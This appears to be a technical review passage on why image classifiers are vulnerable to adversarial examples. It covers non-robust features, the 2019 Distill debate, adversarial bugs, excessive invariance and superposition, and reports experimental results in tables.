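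For each training image, Ilyas and colleagues recorded the activations in the robust network's last layer before the classifier. They then picked another training image at random and changed its pixels by gradient descent, over 1,000 steps, until it produced nearly the same activations. They added the result to a new dataset, which they called robust, with the first image's label. Features that the robust network used should still predict this label. Any others should come from the random starting image, which has nothing to do with the label. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in place of the robust one, which gave a non-robust dataset. Its images mostly still look like their starting images, so many seem mislabelled to a person.

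They trained new networks on both datasets by the ordinary method and tested them on the original CIFAR-10 test images.

| Training method and images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (ℓ2, 0.25) | Robust accuracy (ℓ2, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, robust dataset | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
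| Ordinary, non-robust dataset | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Training on the robust dataset made a network substantially robust, even though the training used no adversarial attacks. The results held when the new network had a different architecture from the filter, so the images did not merely encode the filter's weights. Up to 2,500 steps of PGD and a different attack loss lowered the accuracy by no more than two percentage points.

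Some of the remaining weakness looks like a failure to generalise, because removing fragile features from the training data did not close the robust generalisation gap. At a perturbation budget of 0.25, a network trained on such a dataset had 77.33% robust accuracy on its training images, 62.49% on new images made by the same procedure and 48.27% on ordinary test images.

### Learning from images that look mislabelled

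The relabelling experiment tests more directly what a perturbation contains. Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary ResNet-50 and chose a wrong target class for every training image. They used PGD to perturb each image, by at most 0.5 in ℓ2 norm, until the network classified it as the target. They then labelled each perturbed image with its target class, so a picture of a dog with an invisible perturbation towards "frog" went into the new training set as a frog. They trained a new network on this set alone and tested it on unaltered images with their true labels.

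One set of images used random target classes, so an image's visible content had no relation to its label. The other always used the next class in the list, so every dog was labelled "frog" and every cat "deer". The second set is the harsher test because what a person sees in the image reliably predicts the wrong label. A network that learned from visible shapes would call real dogs frogs and get almost every test image wrong.

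On CIFAR-10, the network trained on random targets classified 63.3% of test images correctly, and the one trained on shifted targets 43.7%. Guessing would give 10%. On Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs grouped into nine kinds of animal, the networks scored 87.9% and 64.4%. Networks trained on the original images reached 95.3% on CIFAR-10 and 96.6% on Restricted ImageNet. The random-target and shifted-target CIFAR-10 networks scored 55% and 44% respectively on a separately collected test set, so their accuracy did not come only from quirks of the usual one.

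A pure generalisation account does not easily explain this result. The second network classified many real photographs correctly, so the perturbations must have contained something that real frogs also have. If the attacks had exploited a quantity that merely happened to fit the first network's training images, the second network would have learned to rely on that quantity and failed on real photographs.

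A control experiment supports this reading. When Ilyas and colleagues built the shifted set with an adversarially trained network, a new network trained on that set fell to 5.8% accuracy on the true labels, while 65.5% of its answers matched the shifted labels. Small perturbations rarely change a robust network's answer, so they added little evidence for the target class, and the new network learned to associate the visible shapes with the wrong labels.

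Fragile features would also explain why attacks transfer, since networks trained on similar data should find similar features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network architectures on the shifted set made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from it were also the ones that, after ordinary training, were fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. Schmidt and colleagues' explanation, that different models lack the same information, also predicts transfer, but not that a network could learn about real animals from the perturbations.

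### The 2019 discussion

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published several comments on this work, most with new experiments, along with the authors' replies. Some commenters asked whether the second network could have learned from something other than fragile features.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, pointed out that an attack can also move robust features. If a feature equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, an attacker who can move it by only 0.1 cannot reverse it. But once random relabelling has reduced the feature's correlation with the label to zero, a push of 0.1 towards each new label creates a small correlation that a network can learn from. Goh trained a linear classifier on ten provably robust features alone. With the random-target set it reached 23.5% on real test images, so robust features explain at least part of that result. With the shifted set it reached 6.81%,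 which is below chance. The shifted set is therefore the better evidence, even though its headline accuracy is lower. It also deals with Goh's mixed features, because reversing the useless part of a mixture would leave the useful part attached to the wrong label.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrong labels without any perturbations. Wallace trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, kept the 18,768 training images it got wrong, and labelled them with its wrong predictions. A new network trained only on these images reached 49.7% accuracy on the real test set. Wallace described both experiments as distillation, in which one model learns to copy another from its answers. A new network even learned to read digits with 91.04% accuracy from pictures of clothing labelled by a digit classifier (a dress labelled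 "8", for instance).

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that copying features is what they had proposed. If the first network's attacks had relied on features that generalise badly, the copy would generalise badly too. Their reply seems right for the perturbed images. But Wallace's result makes it less surprising that a network can learn from "wrong" labels, so the case depends more on the controls.

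The most important comment, Nakkiran (2019), *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, gave a recipe for adversarial examples that contain no such features. Nakkiran trained one network to attack and ten more of the same design from different random starting weights. The attack then minimised

$$L(f, x, y_{\text{target}}) + \mathbb{E}_i\big[L(f_i, x, y)\big]$$

The first term pushes the attacked network $f$ towards the target class. The second keeps the other networks $f_i$ predicting the correct class, which should remove any evidence for the target class that the networks share. Within an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, these attacks fooled $f$ 98.6% of the time but transferred to a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD attacks.

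A network trained on Nakkiran's examples with shifted labels classified only 2.5% of real test images correctly, compared with 23.7% for one trained on ordinary PGD examples. It had learned the visible shapes instead, and 75.9% of its answers followed the shifted labels. This also weakens the distillation argument, because the labels in both sets were the attacked network's own answers, yet only the PGD set passed on what that network had learned about real images.

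Nakkiran also built a problem where overfitting alone makes a network vulnerable to adversarial examples. The images are all black or all white, with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. Pixel values are near −1 or +1, so a simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A deep network trained on 10,000 of these images was still robust after a single pass through the data. Once it had memorised the wrong labels, it failed on almost every test image after a change of 0.01 per pixel. Nakkiran also objected that the formal definition of non-robust features is too easy to satisfy, because for any robust feature one can construct a fragile feature that agrees with it on all the data. If so, every dataset has non-robust features by definition, and only the experiments can show that networks use them.

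Engstrom and colleagues agreed that bugs exist and said they had never meant to deny it. They claimed that removing bugs will not remove adversarial examples, because the fragile features will remain. They added that networks learn nothing from attacks that don't transfer, as one would expect if shared features make attacks transfer. They also pointed to the shifted set, where 43.7% of the network's answers matched the true labels and only 16.2% the shifted ones, as a sign that it relied more on fragile features than on visible ones. But in Nakkiran's replication with ordinary ℓ∞ attacks, the network relied more on visible features, with 40.4% of its answers matching the shifted labels and 23.7% the true ones.

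The relabelling experiment shows that ordinary gradient attacks add real evidence for the target class to an image, and that other networks can learn from this evidence. It does not show how much of a network's weakness comes from such evidence, since an attacker who avoids it can succeed almost as often. It also leaves open whether more data would help. A feature that predicts labels throughout CIFAR-10 might not predict them in a more varied collection of images, and a network trained on that collection might learn to ignore it.

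### Separating feature attacks from bugs

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, took up the question of shares. They define an adversarial bug as an adversarial example that does not work by adding or removing predictive features of the data. To detect bugs, they train four more networks with the same design and method as the attacked one but different random starting weights, and average their outputs. The average, $\tilde f$, should reflect what such networks generally learn from the data. Each adversarial example then gets the score

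$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x_{\text{original}})\,\|\,\tilde f(x_{\text{attacked}})\big)}{r}$$

$JS$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and $r$ is its average value for pairs of ordinary images from the two classes involved. A score of 1 means that, for the other networks, the attacked image differs from the original as much as a real image of the target class would. A score near 0 means that the attack has almost no effect on them, so it exploits a quirk of one network.

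Two checks suggest that the score measures something real. The first repeats the relabelling experiment on CIFAR-10. Models trained on images from ordinary attacks reached test accuracies of 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with shifted ones. Models trained on images from Nakkiran's method reached 11.3% and 7.8%, close to or below the 10% expected from guessing.

The second check applies the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes that the network saw during training. A network should still recognise a real feature after these changes, as it does in ordinary photographs. After the changes, 95.1% of the ordinary attacked images kept the attacker's label. Only 3.9% of the images made by Nakkiran's method did, and 85.7% went back to the true label, so slight changes to the picture usually undid a bug.

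Crawford and colleagues then scored every successful 100-step PGD attack on three ResNet-50 networks with different training. The table gives the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 that scored below 0.10, with each network's robust accuracy in brackets.

| ℓ∞ budget | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware minimisation | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% (66.5%) | 27.8% (79.1%) | – |
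| 3/255 | 39.6% (3.7%) | 16.2% (7.5%) | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% (0.7%) | 3.8% (0.7%) | 42.8% (78.8%) |
| 8/255 | 0.2% (0.7%) | 0.2% (0.6%) | 36.6% (61.6%) |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5% (14.2%) |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5% (1.4%) |

By this measure, most successful attacks on the ordinary network were bugs at the smallest budget, but almost none were at 8/255. Exploiting a bug often takes a smaller perturbation than changing a feature. Once the budget is large enough to change features, PGD mostly does so, probably because predictive features shape the gradients it follows. The pattern was similar on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, where the share of successful attacks that were bugs fell from 34.7% at 3/255 to 1.2% at 16/255.

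The score records only which weakness PGD used, and the network may have others. Nakkiran's attack found bugs for nearly every image at 8/255, the budget at which PGD used almost none. The score also depends on the assumption that networks with different starting weights learn the same features. If the attacked network alone had learned some real feature, an attack on that feature would count as a bug. Crawford and colleagues expect real attacks to lie on a continuum between the two kinds.

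Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is a training method that minimises the worst loss under small changes to the network's weights, whereas adversarial training uses small changes to its inputs. Crawford and colleagues tried SAM because bugs sit in narrow dips of the loss, where a small random change to the image restores the right answer. SAM sharply reduced the share of bugs at small perturbation budgets and raised robust accuracy at 1/255 from 66.5% to 79.1%. But it protects only against bugs, because it did not make the features more robust. The average perturbation needed to change features was 0.013 per colour value (about 3/255) with either ordinary training or SAM, and 0.051 (about 13/255) with adversarial training.

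Adversarial training seems to protect against attacks that exploit bugs as well as those that exploit fragile features. The high bug shares in its column are fractions of a much smaller number of successful attacks. At 5/255, a rough calculation from the clean and robust accuracies suggests that attacks exploit bugs on about 4% of all test images, compared with 13 or 14% for the ordinary network. Some of adversarial training's success therefore comes from repairing quirks of the individual network, so not all of it is evidence for fragile features.

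### Why the robust dataset gives less robustness than expected

In the same measurements from Crawford and colleagues' replication, adversarial training produced a more robust network than ordinary training on a robust dataset. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the adversarially trained network kept 61.6% accuracy and the other kept 2.0%. At 3/255, the figures were 83.2% and 42.2%. The two networks' clean accuracies were similar, at 87.8% and 84.5%.

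Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, had found a similar gap with AutoAttack and concluded that the data cannot be the only source of the weakness. Crawford and colleagues tested whether bugs explain the rest, since a robust dataset does nothing to prevent them, and rejected the idea. At 8/255, only 9.6% of the successful attacks on the network trained on the robust dataset scored below 0.10, so most of them used features. When they then used this network as the filter for another dataset, the fragile features came back, and the new images looked like those of a non-robust dataset.

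Their explanation is that a robust feature can be a combination of many fragile ones. An image that contains the combination also contains those fragile features, and ordinary training can lead a network to rely on any of them that predict the label. If they are right, filtering fragile features out of a dataset can only partly succeed, because which features a network uses also depends on how it processes the image. The robust dataset would then be weaker evidence that fragility is a property of the data than it seemed in 2019. Training on it still made a large difference against perturbations of 3/255, where a network trained on the original images kept only 3.7% accuracy.

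### How general the fragile features are

Ilyas and colleagues counted a feature as useful if it helps to predict labels. Li and colleagues asked whether fragile features also help networks that learn without labels. They trained networks on robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 in four ways: ordinary supervised learning, contrastive learning (matching different views of the same image), filling in hidden patches, and removing noise. They then fitted a linear classifier to each network's representations and divided its accuracy by the accuracy reached with the original images. The lowest ratio across the four methods was 0.791 for the robust dataset and 0.307 for the non-robust one. Using only supervised learning, Ilyas and colleagues had found similar accuracies on unperturbed images for the two kinds of dataset.

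Attacks followed the same pattern, transferring well between different designs of supervised network but poorly between networks that had learned by different methods, even when the design was the same. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts for a particular way of learning and "not real features". That goes further than their results support, because a faint pattern can be good evidence for a label and still be of little help in filling in a missing patch. But the results do limit the claim that any learner can find these features in the data, and they link part of the weakness to training on labels.

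Within supervised learning, the finding extends beyond everyday photographs. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, repeated the relabelling experiment on five medical tasks. Networks trained only on relabelled adversarial images reached 59.24% accuracy on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where guessing gives 50%. Because the targets were random, some of this accuracy could come from the leakage that Goh described. On clean tissue slides, an adversarially trained network reached 76.08% accuracy, compared with 88.55% for an ordinary network. When the slides had blur, noise, altered contrast or similar damage, the adversarially trained network did better, with 45.78% compared with 24.89%. Four of the five tasks showed this reversal.

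The reversal brings the two accounts closer together. The ordinary networks relied on patterns that held for images like those in the training set but failed when the images changed, even without an attacker. The measurements are consistent with saying either that the networks learned the wrong features or that they generalised poorly outside the training distribution.

Fragile features may also mislead networks on unaltered photographs. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained, or robust, one on 50,000 ImageNet test photographs. The ordinary network alone was right on 10.0% of them, and the robust network alone on 4.28%. The robust network's share stayed between about 3% and 5% across 17 comparisons with different robust networks. When fine detail was removed from the photographs that only the robust network had classified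 correctly, the ordinary network classified 31.8% of them correctly. Some of this recovery may be unrelated to fragile features, because any two networks disagree on some images, and the ordinary network's accuracy on these photographs started at zero and could only rise.

Other results in *Natural Jammers* look more like bugs than shared features. Cropping 2% from the edges removed 738 of the 2,140 photographs from the group that only the robust network classified correctly, and added 873 others. Networks of different designs were misled by mostly different photographs. When Zhang and colleagues transplanted the fine detail of a misleading photograph onto another image, the network gave that image the same wrong label in only 0.17% of cases, so the detail rarely misled the network outside its original picture.

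## The case that features are missing or overlap

Fragile features make a network react to changes it should ignore. A network can also ignore changes that should alter its answer, because it has no feature that registers them. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues named this failure excessive invariance and found a way to produce it with almost any image (*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, 2018).

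### Different images with identical outputs

An ordinary classifier discards information at every layer, so it is hard to find out what it has ignored. Jacobsen and colleagues built a classifier that discards nothing until its last step. It uses reversible operations to convert an image of $d$ numbers into a new list of $d$ numbers. The first numbers are the logits, one score per class, and the network picks the class with the highest score. The others, called nuisance variables, contain everything else about the image and don't affect the decision. The network misclassified 29.5% of ImageNet validation images, about as many as a ResNet-18 (30.4%).

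They then combined the logits of one image with the nuisance variables of another and ran the network backwards to get a new image. The new image looked like the second but produced exactly the same 1,000 class scores as the first, so the logits had not captured what makes an object recognisable. Gradient descent gave nearly the same result on a ResNet-152, so the reversible design was not the cause.

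These images fall outside the usual definition of an adversarial example, because the correct answer changes and the network's answer does not. But one image can fit both descriptions. Suppose a network labels a picture of a cat "dog". The network has wrongly changed its answer if we compare the picture with a similar cat picture that it labels correctly, and wrongly kept its answer if we compare it with a dog picture that has the same logits.

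### Why training leaves evidence unused

Jacobsen and colleagues blame cross-entropy, the standard training loss. Their reversible network keeps all the information that an image $x$ carries about its label $y$, and this information divides into two parts:

$$I(y;x) = I(y;z_s) + I(y;z_n\mid z_s)$$

$I$ is mutual information, which measures how much information two quantities share. $z_s$ is the logits and $z_n$ is the nuisance variables, so the last term is the information the nuisance variables would add once the logits are known. Cross-entropy training increases the first term. Once a few features predict the training labels, the last term is close to zero and the loss does not push the network to use any others. The nuisance variables can still hold plenty of evidence that duplicates what the logits contain. On MNIST, a classifier trained on the nuisance variables alone did even better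 than the logits.

The same failure appeared on a version of the concentric-spheres problem with 100 dimensions and radii of 1 and 10. The network reached 100% accuracy, but any point on the inner sphere could be moved to the outer one without changing the network's answer. A classifier trained on the nuisance variables did not have this weakness in the same region. The information needed to tell the spheres apart had therefore reached the network, which counts against a simple lack of data as the cause.

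Their remedy adds a second classifier that tries to predict the label from the nuisance variables. Training rewards the main network for classifying correctly and for keeping information about the label out of the nuisance variables, which pushes that information into the logits. They proved that the logits then keep all their information about the label under attack, provided that the attack adds no information about the label to the nuisance variables and that the logits and nuisance variables do not become informative only in combination. On MNIST, altering the nuisance variables of a network trained this way changed a digit's style but no longer turned it into a different digit.

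In a harder test, Jacobsen and colleagues added one pixel to each training digit, in a position that revealed the class, and left it out of the test images. A ResNet misclassified none of the training images but 73.8% of the test images. The reversible network's test error was 57.1% with ordinary training and 34.7% with the new loss. In a second version, the background texture revealed the class during training, and the test images paired digits and textures at random. The new loss reduced the reversible network's test error from 73.7% to 60.0%.

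The single-pixel result links excessive invariance to ordinary adversarial examples. Removing the pixel leaves the digit unchanged, but the ResNet then misclassifies most digits because it never had to learn their shapes. A defender of the generalisation account could correctly point out that training images without the pixel would have forced the network to learn them. However, more images of the original kind would not have helped, since the pixel would predict the label in all of them. The remedy reduced the errors without any new images, though about a third of the digits were still misclassified.

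### Robustness that hides real differences

Adversarial training can make excessive invariance worse. It trains the network to give the same answer for every input within the perturbation budget around each training image. If a picture of another class lies within that budget, a network that does this perfectly must misclassify it.

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) altered images of handwritten digits, within the perturbation budget, so that human labellers saw a different digit. Robust networks, including some with mathematically certified robustness, kept the original label. An ordinary robustness test would count those answers as correct, because it treats the original label as correct for any change within the budget. The researchers traced the problem to features that predict the label in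 a dataset but can stay the same under changes large enough to alter the true class. A network can therefore rely on features that are too robust as well as ones that are too fragile.

### Features that share dimensions

Even a network that has all the features it needs can fail if those features overlap. A layer's activations are a list of numbers, or equivalently a point in a space with one dimension per number. On the standard picture, each feature is a direction in that space, and the distance along it shows how strongly the feature is present. A space with $m$ dimensions has at most $m$ mutually perpendicular directions, so a network that stores more than $m$ features must let some overlap. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) note in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* that this is common. A ResNet-18 computes scores for 1,000 ImageNet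 classes from 512 numbers, and the language model Llama 3 8B computes scores for more than 128,000 pieces of text from 4,096.

To read the strength of feature $j$, the network projects the activation $h$ onto that feature's direction $v_j$. If the directions have length 1 and $a_i$ is the true strength of feature $i$, the result is

$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,(v_j^\top v_i)$$

The first term is the correct reading. The sum is interference, the contribution of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with $v_j$.

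Suppose a layer has two dimensions and three features. A points along (1, 0), B along (0, 1), and C halfway between them, along (0.71, 0.71). Each feature's reading is the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction. If an input contains only A, at strength 1, the activation is (1, 0), and the readings are 1 for A, 0 for B and 0.71 for C. An attacker who adds B at strength 0.5 moves the activation to (1, 0.5), which changes the readings to 1 for A, 0.5 for B and 1.06 for C. A network that picks the highest reading will then choose C, which the input does not contain.

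Large networks have many more features and smaller overlaps. Suppose 1,000 features each overlap with a target feature by either 0.05 or −0.05. If an ordinary input activates 20 of them at strength 1, the positive and negative contributions mostly cancel, leaving interference of typically about 0.05 × √20, or 0.22. The network can suppress interference of this size by subtracting 0.3 from every reading. An attacker instead changes all 1,000 features by 0.02, increasing those with positive overlap and decreasing those with negative overlap. Each change adds only 0.001 to the target's reading, but together they add 1, as much as the target feature itself would at full strength. Small changes add up in the same way in the linear model of Goodfellow and colleagues, where they are made to pixels instead of features.

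Gorton and Lewis (2025) add in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that the effect can grow from layer to layer, because false activations in one layer become inputs to the next. They argue that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples.

### Changing superposition and changing robustness

Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on small models in which they could measure superposition directly, a design that Elhage and colleagues introduced in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). Each model compresses 100 features into 20 numbers and then tries to reconstruct all 100:

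$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and $b$ is a list of learned offsets that can suppress weak false readings. Sparsity, the share of features that are absent from a typical input, controls superposition. When most features are present at once, overlaps would ruin the reconstruction, so the model stores few. It can store more when features are rare, because they seldom interfere. A stored feature has a direction of length about 1, so adding up the squared weights in $W$ roughly counts the stored features. Dividing this total by the number of dimensions gives the features per dimension.

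They trained 30 models on data in which each feature was present between 10% and 100% of the time. They then attacked each model with perturbations a tenth as long as the average input, chosen to make the reconstruction as bad as possible. Models with more superposition were more vulnerable, except for one clear dip in vulnerability where the models stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. When they repeated the experiment with the attack from the 2022 work, the correlation between superposition and vulnerability was about 0.99.

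Sparsity is an imperfect control, because changing it also changes the data being attacked. Gorton and Lewis think this biases the experiment against their result, since sparse inputs leave an attack fewer active routes through the model.

They also ran the experiment in reverse, training new models on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs. At the same sparsity, these models stored fewer features per dimension than ordinary ones. In the pair they compared in detail, the robust model had about half the average interference between features. Some robust models withstood attacks better than their amount of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the features probably matters as well as their number.

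No comparable experiment exists for a full-sized image network, because nobody knows its true features. Gorton and Lewis measured overlap indirectly, using the error of a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. The error should be higher when a layer holds more overlapping features. They compared versions of ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet against adversarial perturbations with ℓ2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. With the same number of dictionary features allowed per input, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately.

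Attacks also activated more dictionary features. In the last stage of the network, a clean image activated 126 on average, a single-step attack image 128, and a PGD image 351. One would expect the large increase under PGD if strong attacks work by adding up many small activations.

This evidence is much weaker than that from the toy models. Gorton and Lewis could not think of another reason why robust networks would be easier to reconstruct, but one possibility is that adversarial training makes a network discard information. Its activations may then vary in fewer directions, which would make them easier for an autoencoder to reconstruct whether or not the remaining features overlap. The extra activity under PGD is also ambiguous, because a dictionary that suits ordinary activations may need many entries to describe an unusual one. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that the method cannot show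 how much of a real network's vulnerability comes from superposition.

### Predicting the attack from the overlaps

If attackers exploit interference, the overlaps inside a network should determine which perturbation works best. Stevinson and colleagues tested this with an artificial task in which every input value counts as evidence for one class and the correct answer is the class with the largest total. A linear network must compress the evidence for all $k$ classes into $m$ numbers, with $m$ smaller than $k$, before classifying the input. Because the correct answer can be found by adding up the input values for each class, they could check that an attack had not changed it.

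For an attack that moves the answer from class $j$ to class $k$ within an ℓ2 budget, they proved that the best perturbation is

$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_k - w_j)$$

$W_e$ is the matrix that compresses the input, and $w_j$ and $w_k$ are the directions the network uses to score classes $j$ and $k$. To raise class $k$'s score relative to class $j$'s, the attacker pushes the compressed activation along $w_k - w_j$. Multiplying by $W_e^\top$ converts this push into changes to the input. Each input value changes in proportion to the overlap between its own direction and $w_k - w_j$, even if it belongs to a third class.

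In the example with features A, B and C, an attack from A to B pushes along (−1, 1). C's direction, (0.71, 0.71), is perpendicular to this, so the best attack does not change C. If C pointed along (0.71, −0.71) instead, its overlap with the push would be −1.41, and the attack would change C's input more than A's or B's. Stevinson and colleagues use these two arrangements to show that the number of dimensions does not determine what an attack looks like.

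They compared the predicted perturbations with those that PGD found. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 with 30 in 10 and 0.92 with 90 in 30. In a linear network, though, the formula is the gradient of the difference between the two scores. PGD follows gradients, so the predicted and PGD perturbations should agree whether or not the features overlap. Adding a ReLU to the output left the similarities at 0.96 and 0.92 for the two larger settings. An attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs reached 0.86 and 0.79.

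Stronger evidence comes from varying the compression. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples, because any perturbation that changed the network's answer also changed the correct answer. The table gives robust accuracy for two widths as the number of classes per dimension increases.

| Dimensions | 1 class per dimension | 2 per dimension | 3 per dimension | 4 per dimension |
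|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Robust accuracy fell from 92.0% with five classes in five dimensions to 31.0% with six classes in two dimensions. More classes make the task harder, but that explains little of the decline. In this task, superposition causes the vulnerability.

### Why attacks might transfer

The same task suggests why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Two networks whose feature directions differ only by a rotation have the same overlaps, so the same perturbation works best against both. Stevinson and colleagues expected patterns in the data to push networks towards similar arrangements, because features that often occur together interfere less if they do not overlap.

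In one experiment, researchers trained networks with seven classes and two dimensions from different random starting weights. When the inputs were independent, each network arranged its features differently and only 5% of attacks transferred between networks. When the inputs were correlated in pairs, 33% transferred. When a single pattern of correlations linked all the classes, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement and 98% of attacks transferred.

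Schmidt and colleagues explain transfer by a shared lack of data, and Ilyas and colleagues by shared fragile features. Stevinson and colleagues explain it by a shared arrangement of features that are all real evidence. Ilyas and colleagues attribute fragility to a pattern in the images, so any network that uses the pattern is vulnerable. Stevinson and colleagues instead attribute it to how a network encodes its features, so a feature could be robust in one network and fragile in another that stores it close to something else.

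Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition could also explain how networks learn from relabelled adversarial images, since the perturbations activate combinations of useful features. This explanation works only if features tend to overlap when they are related. If a perturbation towards "frog" activates unrelated features that overlap with the frog feature, a second network will learn to associate frogs with those unrelated features, which will not help it recognise real frogs.

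Tests on image classifiers give that assumption some support. Stevinson and colleagues found that networks trained from different starting weights developed similar overlaps between classes, and that similar-looking classes, such as cats and dogs, tended to lie close together.

### Tests on vision transformers

For these tests, Stevinson and colleagues mostly used vision transformers, networks that process an image as a sequence of small patches. They inserted a narrow layer just before the final classifier to force the class directions to overlap. They used only the final weights to predict how an attack from one class to another would affect all the other classes, then measured how strongly the actual pixel changes pushed towards each class. For example, an attack that turned a truck into a car also pushed towards "ship" and away from "horse".

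On CIFAR-10, the correlation between prediction and measurement was 0.89 when the narrow layer had 2 dimensions and 0.16 when it had 10, one for each class. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100. These figures leave out the original and target classes, which would match by construction. Part of the correlation still follows from algebra, because in a two-dimensional layer almost any shift from one class towards another must change the other classes' scores in the predicted pattern.

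A network can also develop a bottleneck that wasn't built into its design. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, tends to confine activations to fewer directions. As Stevinson and colleagues increased weight decay, the number of dimensions that accounted for 95% of the variation in a 384-dimensional layer fell from 29 to 6. The correlation between predicted and measured effects rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

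But the attacks succeeded about as often when the overlaps were small. The next table shows CIFAR-10 results for the vision transformer with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255.

| Dimensions in the narrow layer | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on blurred, noisy and similar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 50.2% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 66.5% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 74.8% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 77.2% |

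Stevinson and colleagues take this as evidence that compression does not cause vulnerability merely by making the network less capable, because accuracy on damaged images rose with clean accuracy and robust accuracy did not. But robust accuracy rose by only 2.3 percentage points as the layer widened, even though average overlap between the class directions fell from 0.61 to 0.12. Among images that the network classified correctly before the attack, the share it still classified correctly afterwards fell from about 20% to 15%. Overlap in the final layer shaped the attacks on these networks, but removing most of it did not make the networks robust. The attacks must have exploited something else, perhaps overlaps in earlier layers.

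Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient to create adversarial vulnerability, but they don't claim that it is necessary. They expect attacks to use whichever weakness requires the smallest perturbation, and superposition may be that weakness in some networks and a minor factor in others.

### Which features adversarial training drops

Gorton and Lewis showed that adversarial training reduces superposition in toy models but did not show how. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, by Adam Elimadi, repeated their experiment and counted the features each model stored. At four levels of sparsity, adversarially trained models dropped more features than ordinary ones, and the dropped features usually had more interference than the kept ones. Elimadi chose these levels because the effect was consistent there. Both kinds of model dropped most features at lower sparsity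 and kept them all at higher sparsity.

Elimadi then made data with 30 strong features, multiplied by 6, and 70 weak ones, multiplied by 0.2. The weak features stood in for non-robust features. At every level of sparsity, the adversarially trained model dropped exactly the 70 weak features, while the ordinary model dropped none at the two highest levels.

The perfect match is largely due to the experiment's design. The attack budget was a tenth of the average input length, and the strong features account for nearly all of that length. The budget was therefore roughly five to seven times the largest value a weak feature could take. An attacker with that budget can erase or imitate any weak feature, so a model trained against the attack gains little by storing one. These weak features are fragile, like those Ilyas and colleagues describe, but they don't predict a label, because the models reconstruct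 their inputs rather than classify them.

If adversarial training removes fragile features, and superposition falls because fewer features remain, the fall could be a side effect of the training rather than the reason the networks became robust. The reduced superposition in robust networks would then be little evidence of what made the ordinary networks vulnerable. The evidence that overlap itself causes vulnerability would come mainly from experiments that vary compression or sparsity directly, and so far these have worked clearly only in toy models.

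### Narrow layers and curved features

Evidence from the shapes of networks is disputed. Huang and colleagues (2022) found that deep, narrow networks were more robust than comparable shallow, wide ones. If overlap between features (superposition) makes networks vulnerable, one might expect the reverse, because narrow layers have fewer dimensions for their features. Defenders of the superposition account reply that two networks with the same number of neurons and the same features should have similar amounts of superposition, whatever their shape. Their critics answer that each layer has to carry the information needed for the final decision, so a narrow layer must pack it more densely. Researchers cannot yet settle this because they cannot count the features in each layer of a real network. Depth could also improve robustness for an unrelated reason.

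The formula for interference also has a weakness, because it assumes that features are directions whose effects add up. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found cases in language models where this assumption fails. Adding one vector to a model's activations steered it towards four different tasks, depending on the vector's length. Two vectors that each steered the model towards one task steered it towards an unrelated task when added together. If features behave like this in the networks that attackers target, a sum of overlaps will not fully predict what a perturbation does.

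### Do cleaner neurons count against the account?

Much of the original case for superposition came from neurons that seemed to represent several unrelated things, such as one in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers had misread this evidence. Cammarata had helped produce some of it, including a circuit in the image network InceptionV1 that seemed to store a car feature among unrelated dog neurons. A second look found no later neuron that read the car feature back out of those dog neurons.

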